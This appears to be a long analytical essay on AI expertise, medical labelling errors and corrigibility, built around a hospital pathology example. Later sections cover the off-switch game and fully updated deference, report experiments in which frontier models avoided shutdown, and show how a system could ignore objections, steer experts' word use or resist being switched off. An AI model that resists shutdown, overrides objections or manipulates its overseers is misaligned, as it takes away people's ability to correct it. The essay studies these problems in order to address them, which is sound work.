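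The researchers also don't know which features of the knee the network uses, and X-rays contain some surprising information. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, another team trained a network to predict from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans. Bones don't show this directly, so the network must have used something correlated with it. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists more dangerous cases. Some networks that seemed to detect collapsed lungs were relying on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In another case, which scanner was used predicted hip fractures perfectly.

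Developers can look for such shortcuts by hiding parts of the image. *Mask of Truth* reports that this method gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, it found no sign of a problem in the accuracy figures, but a network can look at the right part of the eye and still use the wrong feature. The checks in the knee study make a shortcut less likely there, but they can't exclude one that nobody thought of.

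### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in expert labels also distort the tests that people use to evaluate systems, which is why the panel's verdicts ranked system A above system B. Most of the datasets that Northcutt and colleagues examined didn't rely on specialists, but more recent audits have found the same problem in tests that specialists wrote or checked.

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions written by experts in many fields. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had official answers that conflicted with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. People have made only a few atoms of this element, each lasting a fraction of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson probably isn't a gas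 and hardly counts as part of the Earth. The exam's organisers had experts review a similar set of questions and estimated that about 18% of the answers were in dispute.

These high rates arise partly because the organisers kept only questions that leading AI models had got wrong. Suppose experts submit 10,000 questions, 5% of which have a wrong official answer, and the models answer 90% of the others correctly. The filter removes 8,550 good questions and keeps 950. It also keeps nearly all of the 500 bad ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. About a third of the questions in the finished exam then have wrong official answers.

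As models improve, the test questions they still fail are increasingly the faulty ones. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 programming tasks that one of its models often failed, all from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that software engineers had screened by hand. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws, and many had tests that rejected working code. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the official solutions in training, which can help a model pass even a faulty test.

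Known errors can be useful, though. If a hospital learns from autopsies that the panel was wrong about certain samples, it can keep those samples out of the training data and see what the system makes of them. A system that gives the panel's wrong answer again and again has probably learned to copy the panel. (It might also find those samples hard for the same reason as the pathologists did, so the hospital should compare them with samples that are equally hard but correctly labelled.)

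### Beating experts who disagree

Often there is no autopsy, and the answer key is whatever most experts said. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* how such a key can make a poor system look like an expert. They treat each expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin that matches the majority with probability $p$, so another expert's expected accuracy is also $p$. If doctors typically split three to two, $p$ is 0.6, and a doctor who judges 100 cases has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. If $p$ falls to 0.5, the doctor does no better than someone guessing at random.

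Elangovan and colleagues had three radiologists and several AI models read 500 chest X-rays, then compared their answers with a key provided by five other radiologists. The three radiologists matched the key 95% of the time when all five agreed, but only 63% of the time when the five split three to two.

The comparison with AI also changed. Elangovan and colleagues scored radiologists and AI models from 0 to 1 on spotting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, using a measure that counts both missed devices and false alarms. Where the key was unanimous, the radiologists scored 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 each scored more than 0.22 lower. Where the key was split, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the AI models about 0.76. So the AI models scored higher only where the key was the least reliable guide to who was right. Earlier studies had averaged over all such cases and reported that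 AI matched radiologists on this dataset, with scores of 0.60 and 0.62.

An AI system can also be more accurate than every individual expert by predicting the majority's answer. Suppose each of five doctors is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 94% of the time, and so is a system that has learned to predict it, though the system has no information beyond what the doctors have collectively.

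Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases where experts agree and cases where they disagree. This removes much of the distortion from chance disagreement, but it relies most on the unanimous cases, and unanimous experts can still be wrong. If all the pathologists miss the same unusual form of the disease, a system that detects it will lose marks on the cases whose labels look most trustworthy.

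## Who counts as an expert once the system is the best judge

A system that detects a form of the disease that every pathologist misses is a better judge of it than any of them. If the system is told to treat "what the experts call diseased", it matters who the experts are. "The experts" could mean certain people, such as the pathologists now on the hospital's panel, or a role held by whoever judges best at the time.

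While the pathologists were the best judges, "the experts" referred to the same people whether it named them or the role of best judge, so nobody had to choose between the two readings. If it names the role, better judges replace worse ones without anyone rewriting the instruction. That suits a hospital that wrote its instruction in 1980 and wouldn't want the best pathologists of 1980 to govern treatment today. But the role also passes to the system once the system judges better than the panel.

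### Deferring to itself

Let $J(x)$ be the system's verdict on sample $x$, and $R(x)$ the right verdict under the instruction. If the right verdict is whatever the best judge says, and the system is the best judge, then

$$R(x) = J(x) \quad \text{for every sample } x.$$

The system can't get anything wrong. If it labels all 1,000 samples healthy, then none is diseased, and the hospital has nobody to treat. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to sort the samples into diseased and healthy, and any of them would be correct if the system chose it.

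The choice of the best judge can be circular too. Suppose the hospital ranks judges by how often they give the right verdict, and defines the right verdict as the best judge's verdict. Then whichever judge it treats as best scores 100%, whether that is system B, the panel, or system C, which repeats all the panel's errors and adds 55 of its own.

The hospital can avoid this problem by ranking judges against something other than verdicts, such as which patients get worse. But then the judges are trying to identify the disease itself, and even the best judge's verdict is only evidence about it. B may still rely on its own judgment, as anyone who knows the most about a subject does, but an autopsy can show that B was wrong.

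When experts decide what a concept applies to, no independent test can show that they are wrong, as an autopsy can for a diagnosis. If "planet" applies to whatever the best astronomers count as a planet, a system that became the best astronomer could stop counting Neptune as one, and nobody could call that a mistake. The system would gain this power simply by knowing more, although the astronomers who demoted Pluto did so by vote.

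A definition that Lange takes from the philosopher Christoph Jäger would stop the system from deferring to itself. Someone's authority on a subject must be in a substantially better position than they are to know about it. Nobody is in a better position than themselves, so the system can't be its own authority. But once it has overtaken everyone, it has no authority to follow. Lange treats expertise differently, as a threshold that experts meet by knowing more about their subject than most people in their community. Pathologists still meet that threshold after a machine has overtaken them, but so does the machine, so the hospital has to say which experts it means.

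### Names, institutions and human experts

The simplest repair is to list the experts by name. The system can't add itself to the list, and the people on it can keep learning and changing their minds, unlike a panel whose views are fixed as of a certain date. But they will retire and die, and although they could choose successors, they may choose badly or ask the system whom to choose.

Someone can also stay on the list of experts after the reasons for trusting them have lapsed. *Disagreement and Deference* (Friend and Ludlow, 2003) discusses this in a dialogue. One character, Harvey, argues that people have to earn semantic deference against rivals, and earn it again as circumstances change. His opponent Calliope objects that evolution could have given all medical experts pointy heads and made everyone else follow them without thinking. Harvey answers that this wouldn't be deference, and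 compares it to Richie, who automatically lets men in leather jackets settle what counts as "cool" and can't say why. A hospital might be content to use pointy heads as a sign of expertise if they were reliable, but it would need some way to notice when they stopped being reliable.

Naming an institution, such as a national college of pathologists, solves the problem of succession. Institutions train new members and have procedures for settling disagreements. Harvey questions how much authority their credentials give them. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables, which made them subject to import taxes, but botanists didn't have to change their classification. If someone dumps tea leaves into the water supply, a chemist has no special authority over whether the taps now supply tea or very impure water. A college of pathologists may likewise have authority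 over how to classify tumours, but not over whether a harmless growth is a disease.

Institutions can also change who speaks for them. If the college admits the system as a member, or lets it draft the reports that busy doctors sign, then following the instruction to defer to the college means deferring to the system, even though no one has broken a rule.

The hospital could instead require the experts to be human. This rules out self-deference directly, but the hospital loses 55 correct verdicts if the panel can overrule system B. Letting doctors work with the AI recovers some of these, but perhaps not all. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The trial didn't show that doctors and AI together were better than the AI alone.

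The requirement has a loophole if the system is allowed to pick the human. Suppose 20 qualified pathologists each misjudge 5.5% of samples, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them misjudges a given sample is $1 - 0.945^{20}$, or about 68%. The system could usually find a qualified person who supports a wrong verdict, so people have to choose the experts before anyone knows what they will say.

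### When the experts repeat the system

Each of these repairs can make a human the official source of the verdict, but the judgment behind it may still be the system's. For example, pathologists who see the system's answer before giving their own may adopt it, and the hospital will count their answer as human confirmation.

When the panel judges independently, its agreement that a sample is diseased multiplies the odds of disease by 18, since it flags 90% of diseased samples and only 5% of healthy ones. Now suppose the panel accepts the system's verdict unchecked on 80% of samples, chosen at random, and judges the rest independently. Its agreement then multiplies the odds by only

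$$\frac{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.90}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.98}{0.81} \approx 1.2.$$

If the system is the better judge, copying it improves the panel's record of accuracy but removes the panel's value as a check on the system.

Several experiments have measured how far doctors follow such advice. The closest to the panel example is *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases both with and without an AI, with a four-week break in between. The AI raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7% and their agreement with each other from 0.55 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But pathologists who follow the same adviser will agree more often even when the adviser is wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they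 are right than it used to be.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a judgment that had been right. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. If an expert gives the AI a weight of $w$, then

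$$\text{final} = (1-w)\cdot\text{own} + w\cdot\text{AI},$$

and the final answer differs from the AI's by only $1-w$ times as much as the expert's own answer did. With a weight of one half, an expert who privately disagrees by 20 percentage points reports a disagreement of 10. A larger panel doesn't solve this. The experts' own errors may cancel out, but half of the AI's error remains in the average however many of them there are. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, and time pressure made everyone rely on it more.

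Other experiments deliberately gave doctors wrong advice. In one, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar simulation in which doctors in training decided how to manage breast-imaging cases.

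| Doctors | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Doctors in training, choosing management | 84.0% | 67.3% |

In the second study, wrong advice mostly hurt doctors early in their training. The radiologists did much worse, and wrong advice nearly halved the accuracy of even the very experienced ones. But their adviser was wrong on 30% of the later cases and had been set up to look trustworthy, so these figures can't be used to predict how often doctors make such mistakes in an ordinary clinic.

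Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that physicians deferred more selectively. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answers with sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong.

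Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but the result is discouraging because asking an AI to cite its sources is a standard way to keep people from trusting it blindly.

Human advisers can mislead doctors too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues labelled some advice as an AI's, though people had written all of it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Doctors can also influence AI. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers gave AI models 61 published cases and compared the models' lists of possible diagnoses with clinicians' lists. The share of comparisons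 with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5% after the models saw the clinician's reasoning. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to collect both before either side sees the other's.

None of these studies followed a panel through years of work with a system that is almost always right. A pathologist who has checked such a system 1,000 times and found one error has little reason to keep checking, and may lose the ability to check it if they stop practicing.

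### Adding to the doctors' reasons

It isn't obvious that the pathologist *should* go on checking. According to what Lange calls the track-record argument, people who want to be right should replace their own reasons with the verdict of an authority that is right more often than they are, because mixing in their own opinion only makes the result worse.

Lange rejects this for AI. The system may have missed something that the doctor knows, its successes may make it look infallible, and a doctor who adopts an unexplained verdict gives up her own reasons without gaining new ones. Lange thinks people should give the system's verdict strong weight by default, but treat it as one reason among others. They should withhold deference if any of these conditions holds: the question is outside the area where people have validated the system, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable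 person or AI disagrees, or the doctor has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

The doctor's own judgment can help show when the system's answer needs checking. Suppose the system is right 99% of the time and a pathologist 94.5%, their errors are independent, and a sample is equally likely to be diseased or healthy. If they disagree, the system is about 85% likely to be right. The pathologist should still favor its answer, as the track-record argument implies. But the chance that the system is wrong has risen from 1% to 15%, which may well justify another test. If a second, equally good pathologist independently disagrees with the system too, the system is about 75% likely to be wrong. If both pathologists had simply adopted the system's answer, nobody would have known that the sample needed another look.

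Lange's view is therefore the better one for the hospital, provided the pathologists record their opinions before they see the system's. But the benefit shrinks as the system improves. A system that is right 99.99% of the time is still about 97% likely to be right after both pathologists have disagreed with it. No person is then comparably reliable, so Lange's third ground no longer applies to people, but the fourth still does, because a patient may have told the pathologist something that isn't in the records.

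Lange also expects this kind of deference to prevent experts from losing their skills, since they have to stay alert for reasons to override the system. The experiments give some reason to doubt this, because most of the doctors in them were free to keep their own answers and many still gave up correct ones.

### When later usage settles an earlier instruction

Independent human experts can also change how they use a word after someone has given the instruction. According to temporal externalism, what people mean by a word now can depend partly on how they use it later, so such changes can affect what the instruction meant all along. The philosopher Henry Jackman defends this view in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999), arguing that anyone who lets a community's past and present usage help fix meaning has little reason to exclude its future usage.

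Around 1820, naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a type of zebra in Kenya. A few years later they named a different-looking type, in what is now Zimbabwe, "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and that one gradually shades into the other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have called all these animals Grant's zebras, and would have thought they had discovered that Grant's zebras lose the stripes on their feet towards the south. Either way, they would not have thought they had changed the meaning of the name. Jackman accepts the naturalists' view in both cases, so "Grant's zebra has striped feet", said in 1820, was true given what happened later, but would have been false if they had explored the Zambezi first.

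For Jackman, a later change in usage counts only if the new usage was, from the start, one possible way of making the old usage consistent. "Girl" once applied to boys as well, but nobody concludes that people who used it that way were mistaken. Jackman (2005), in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, adds that people must have changed their usage because of what they learned about the world or to remove a contradiction. The change in "zipper" doesn't count, because it became a general word only through the brand's success.

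Suppose the pathologists haven't decided whether a new strain of the bacterium causes the same disease. The hospital has 100 patients, 15 of them with the new strain, and the system can cure only the old one. If the pathologists later count both strains as the disease, the system will have cured 85 of 100 patients, but if they count only the old strain, it will have cured 85 of 85. On Jackman's view, the second decision would mean that the instruction "treat this disease" never covered the other 15. The system could therefore raise its success rate from 85% to 100% by influencing how the pathologists classify the new strain, without curing anyone else.

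Jackman also describes islanders who know no flying things except birds, and whose word "ave" could mean either "bird" or "flying thing". If they first see a plane in the air, they call it an ave, and when it lands they conclude that not all aves are alive. If they first see one on the ground, they don't call it an ave, and when it takes off they conclude that other things can fly too. A system that chose which patients the pathologists saw first could steer their use of a word in the same way, without lying.

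Jackman's conditions don't exclude this, because both classifications were open from the start and the pathologists would have good reasons for either. The order of discovery would be planned here, rather than accidental as it was with the zebras. Jackman could add that usage doesn't count if an interested party has steered it, but people steer usage too, often for good reasons. Philosophers call deliberate attempts to improve concepts conceptual engineering, and Jackman's *Construction and continuity* links the recent enthusiasm for it to debates about conceptual change. Someone would have to say which influences disqualify a change, and a useful system will influence much of what pathologists see.

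The opposing view, presentism, is that what people mean by a word depends only on how it has been used up to the time they speak. The philosopher Jessica Brown defends it with a thought experiment. Suppose linguists in 1820 had predicted, on good evidence, that people would later apply "Grant's zebra" more widely. The naturalists would have expected the name to change meaning, and wouldn't have doubted what they were saying about the animals' feet.

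Jackman replies that linguists predict changes like the one to "zipper", which don't count anyway. If we learned that in three years scientists will no longer call some substance a protein, we would suspect that it isn't a protein today. That seems right, but a presentist can explain it equally well, since the scientists will presumably have discovered something about the kind that "protein" already refers to. It doesn't follow that a later *choice* between two open classifications was part of the meaning all along.

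Presentism is the safer rule for interpreting an instruction, whether or not it is true of English. If usage when the hospital gave the instruction didn't settle whether the new strain was included, a later decision to include or exclude it amounts to a new instruction, which the hospital can give or withhold. The system gains nothing by steering that decision unless the hospital adopts it. The rule also has little downside where there is an underlying kind, because later discoveries can still show that earlier verdicts were wrong.

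The hospital can't secure this by writing "in the sense the word has today", because on Jackman's view that sense itself depends on later usage. It would do better to use Jackman's notion of what is settled, on which a word's extension is settled at a given moment if it is the same however history continues from there. The rule for patients is then the same as for a word with several open readings. The system treats those who count as diseased however usage might reasonably develop, and asks about the rest. The 85 patients with the old strain would be in the first group, and the hospital would keep the other 15 on record as an open question.

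### Categories that people lack

So far the system has taken its categories from people, but it may also find categories that people don't have. Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. A system searches medical records, weather patterns, court rulings and traffic data, and finds a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor may be an unknown disease, or it may fit no human category. Cappelen and Dever use the term "alien content" for content that fits no human category.

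People can't translate the system's term for the factor because they have nothing to translate it into. They could instead find a human idea that does a similar job, which Cappelen and Dever call bridging. "I am in pain" doesn't mean the same as "ouch", but it reports what "ouch" expresses, and that is often enough. In the same way, a doctor could treat the factor as a kind of infection until a case came up where the two differ.

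The other option is to adopt the category by deferring, as people did with "gloobish". Cappelen and Dever doubt that this always works. In human languages, deferring to someone may be enough to share their meaning, but a machine's language may work differently. If its contents come from causal contact between users, people might acquire them by working with the system for a while. If they depend on conventions of trust and truthfulness, there may be no convention for people to join, because machines may be unable to take part in one.

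The gap also matters when the system lacks a concept that people have. For example, nobody can forbid a system to harm people if it has no concept of harm. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for a concept the system does have that depends on facts about human flourishing, and using that instead.

If the pathologists do manage to take over a word for the factor, they can talk about it, just as Putnam could talk about elms without being able to recognise one. But botanists can check each other's identifications of elms, while only the system can tell what has the factor. Harvey, in Friend and Ludlow's dialogue, says that a farmer can test someone who offers to label trees by having them label a few, but that works only if somebody already knows what those trees are. The pathologists could still test the consequences by removing the factor from some randomly chosen districts and seeing whether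 people there live longer. If they did, that would show that the system had found something real, but the pathologists still couldn't tell whether the system was right about any particular patient.

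## Whether the experts' objection can still stop the system

Pathologists can tell a system to stop even when they can't judge whether it is right about a patient. They may think it has made a mistake, or be unable to rule one out. A system that knows more than they do will often have good evidence that the mistake is theirs, and it isn't obvious why it should stop in that case.

### The off-switch game

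Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two other computer scientists suggested in 2017 that a system that aims to do what is good for people, but is unsure what that is, has a reason to heed an objection because it can learn something from it. In their model, the off-switch game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action to a person and wait. If it waits, it acts if she approves and switches off if she refuses.

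Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses and nothing happens. Asking is worth

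$$0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 0 = 18.$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person judges perfectly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Pathologists don't judge perfectly, so the next two calculations go beyond Russell's example. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A good action then goes ahead in only 90% of cases, and a bad one, worth −20 on average, goes ahead in 10%. Asking is worth

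$$0.6 \times 0.9 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 0.1 \times (-20) = 15.4,$$

which is still much better than 10. The person could be wrong up to about 31% of the time before asking stopped being worthwhile.

Now suppose the system learns exactly what the action is worth. The person judges as well as she did before, but she no longer knows anything the system doesn't. If the system decides alone and acts only when the value is positive, the result is worth 18 on average. Leaving the decision to her is still worth 15.4, so deferring now loses 2.6, of which 1.8 comes from good actions she blocks and 0.8 from bad ones she lets through.

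This can happen even if the system doesn't know everything. In Neth's version, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfect judge is worth 40.5. If the judge is wrong about 1.2% of the time, asking is no better than booking right away.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening, since Rob can be willing to hear Alice's opinion and still ignore it. If Alice gives the wrong answer 2% of the time and refuses the hotel, there is about an 84% chance that she really would dislike it. But she would dislike it only mildly, whereas if her refusal is a mistake, the hotel is worth 45 to her on average, so Rob expects to gain about 2.8 by booking it anyway.

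This may be sensible if Rob started out with reasonable beliefs about Alice. But Neth points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing down exactly what people want. If people can give misleading answers, designers instead have to write down the right starting beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard.

### Systems that know what the experts know

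*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. In one, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

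| Her computer | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs code for version 1 without asking, since that code can at worst fail harmlessly, and asks only about code for version 2. So even a perfectly rational person can be better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking her.

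Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to ask, even if neither knows the whole truth. The same is true if the person can tell it everything she knows. So if pathologists fully explained an objection, the system would no longer have this reason to defer to it.

Better information doesn't always give people more chances to refuse either. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person knows only whether she has version 1 or version 2, the assistant asks about all code. If she can also tell version 1.0 from 1.1, the best plan is for the assistant to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. When it asks, she can infer which type of code it has and avoid the one disastrous combination. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3, but she gets fewer chances to refuse.

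The person benefits in all these examples because she and the assistant have the same goal. A hospital can't assume that its system shares its goal. A system with a slightly wrong goal would bypass the pathologists in the same way, and by that goal, doing so would count as helping.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection to relying on uncertainty, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out, applies even before the system knows more than people do. Imagine an AI that thinks its true goal is $U_1$, $U_2$ or $U_3$, each with a probability of one third. It also believes that people, left to themselves, would serve the true goal fairly well. It starts to pursue $U_1$, sees its programmers approaching the off switch, and concludes that $U_1$ is wrong. $U_2$ and $U_3$ are now equally likely, and the AI has five options:

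- continue with $U_1$
- switch to $U_2$
- switch to $U_3$
- pursue whatever is best on average for $U_2$ and $U_3$
- shut down and leave everything to people

Let $u$ be the outcome of the plan that is best on average, and let $v_2$ and $v_3$ be what people would achieve by themselves if the true goal were $U_2$ or $U_3$. The AI prefers to shut down if

$$\tfrac12 U_2(u) + \tfrac12 U_3(u) < \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3).$$

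For example, suppose the AI could achieve 100 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, while a compromise would achieve 50 whichever goal is right. People would achieve 60 on their own. The AI shuts down because 60 is more than 50, even though it is much better than people at pursuing either goal.

But the AI has a sixth option, which is to avoid being shut down, find out which goal is right, and then pursue it. If finding out reduces the value by 5, this option is worth 95. The AI only has to expect that it will learn the right goal, so a system that expects to understand the pathologists' goal by next month has a reason to stop them from shutting it down today.

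If designers made the AI believe that it could never learn the true goal, they would also remove its reason to defer to people. The AI defers only because it believes that what people do depends on the true goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky on this question, gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to shut it down and point out that it doesn't know the colour yet. It asks them, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

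Russell objected that an AI could be certain its goal was to make paperclips only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. He also argued that if the AI's goal was wrong by only 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He also thought that any learning rule people currently know how to write would lead to a goal far from what they want. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

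Defenders of the uncertainty approach have taken Russell's point further. Suppose the true goal is among the candidates, and the AI has learned all it can. If it still thinks that shutting down would be worse for people, it is probably right, and people should be glad that it refuses. On this view, refusing does harm only if the AI reasons badly or its designers left out the true goal, which are serious problems but not problems with deference.

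Leaving the true goal out of the options a system considers can mislead it, even if it otherwise learns well. Suppose it considers only two definitions of a disease, both wrong, and starts by treating them as equally likely. Each objection from the pathologists is twice as likely under the second definition as under the first. After taking ten objections into account, the system is almost certain of the second definition, with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour.

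Sceptics can accept this diagnosis and still think that Yudkowsky's objection succeeds. Designers want an off switch in case they have failed to build a system that learns the right goal, so a switch that works only when they have succeeded doesn't protect them. Uncertainty could still be useful for a while, since current systems are far from having learned everything, and research on human judgment might improve quickly enough to keep up with them. That seems fair. A hospital could probably make its list of candidate definitions long enough to include the true definition of an infectious disease, but doing the same for "what is good for patients" would be much harder.

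### Separating meaning from authority

So far, the system has stopped only if it predicted that stopping would serve its goal. People could instead have a right to stop it even when they are mistaken. In medicine, a competent adult already has a similar right to refuse an operation. A surgeon who is sure that the refusal is a mistake still has to accept it, although it doesn't change which disease the patient has.

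The system's target can be the underlying kind while the panel of pathologists keeps the power to stop a treatment. The panel's objection doesn't change who is ill, and the system can keep saying that the panel is wrong. The system must let the panel's decision stand, which is practical deference, but it doesn't have to believe the panel.

A hospital can have good reason to want the right to stop the system even if the system is usually correct. Suppose that stopping a good treatment programme does 1 unit of harm and letting a bad one run does 50. If the system is 99.9% sure its programme is good, it would carry on, because the expected harm is 0.999 from stopping and 0.05 from continuing. But the hospital can't see whether this confidence is justified. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the programme is bad, the expected harm is 0.9 from stopping and 5 from continuing. Both calculations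 can be reasonable because the hospital and the system have different evidence, and a right to stop lets the hospital act on its own evidence.

The right to object can harm patients. In the panel example, System B tracks the disease and proposes to treat 10 sick patients whom the panel cleared. If the panel objects every time, those 10 go untreated. The 45 healthy people whom the panel wrongly flagged still avoid unnecessary treatment, because B never proposed to treat them and an objection can't force it to.

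The same right works less well against system C, which repeats all the panel's errors and adds 55 of its own. It protects the 10 healthy people whom the panel cleared but C would treat. But C would also leave untreated 45 sick patients whom the panel caught, and stopping C doesn't help them unless a doctor can take over. A hospital that dismissed its doctors after buying the system could still switch it off, but would have nobody to treat its patients.

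### Building a system that accepts being stopped

Designers could reward a system for accepting objections, but if the reward is fixed, the system will ignore an objection when ignoring it is worth more than the reward. For example, a reward of 5 for accepting Alice's refusal won't stop an assistant that knows the hotel is worth 20 to her.

Some proposals therefore put obedience first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that shutdown commands need strict priority over every other task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) divides a system's objective into five parts and ranks them so that no amount of success at the task can make up for failing to defer. Deferring to people comes first, followed by preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and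 doing the task.

A system that strictly ranked the switch above everything else would give up any number of cures to make the switch one billionth more reliable, and it might never treat anyone. Designers can avoid this by ignoring very small differences in reliability, but they then have to decide what counts as small.

A right to stop the system also requires more than a working switch. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" for systems that accept correction. They said such a system must also not deceive its programmers, must tend to repair broken safety measures, and must preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. Honesty matters as much as the switch because the panel can object only to treatments it knows about.

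*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to systems that are already trying to serve a person's interests. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts changes to the goal. This fits well with separating meaning from authority, since people wouldn't need to get the goal right before relying on the switch.

A 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows why such a modification may be necessary. It rests on six assumptions about an agent's preferences and choices, including that tampering with its shutdown button doesn't matter to the agent in itself. An agent that meets all six will prevent people from pressing the button whenever it prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses it.

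Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem leaves out how a request to shut down may change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog, for example, would like to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and the agent may also care about respecting people's wishes.

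A request from experts is weak evidence if the system already knows everything that led to it, as Garber and colleagues' result suggests. But a system that knows more than its experts can still care about respecting their request, however little it learns from it. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments for catastrophic risk need the further assumption that systems will care very little about people's wishes, even when people state them emphatically.

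The experiments don't settle how much AI systems care about avoiding shutdown. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still avoided it 2% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions also explained how to shut down.

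Confusion about conflicting instructions may therefore explain much of the resistance. These models are now old, and the task was harmless. More importantly, the models had no good reason to think that the people shutting them down were making a mistake. A better test for the hospital would give a model strong evidence that an order to stop was wrong and check whether it obeyed.

### Agents that don't mind when they stop

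Thornley's own proposal doesn't depend on the experts being right or on the agent having a good goal. It is to train agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, but still prefer some runs to others of the same length. For example, a medical system trained this way would have no preference between being shut down tonight and being shut down next week.

| The system's choice | Cures if shut down tonight | Cures if shut down next week | Chance of shutdown tonight |
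|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 30 | 90% |
| Resist | 9 | 29 | 10% |

An ordinary system would resist, because it expects 27 cures by resisting and only 12 by cooperating. Thornley's agent ignores these overall expectations and compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Resisting takes some effort, so it leads to fewer cures whether the shutdown comes tonight or next week, and the agent therefore cooperates.

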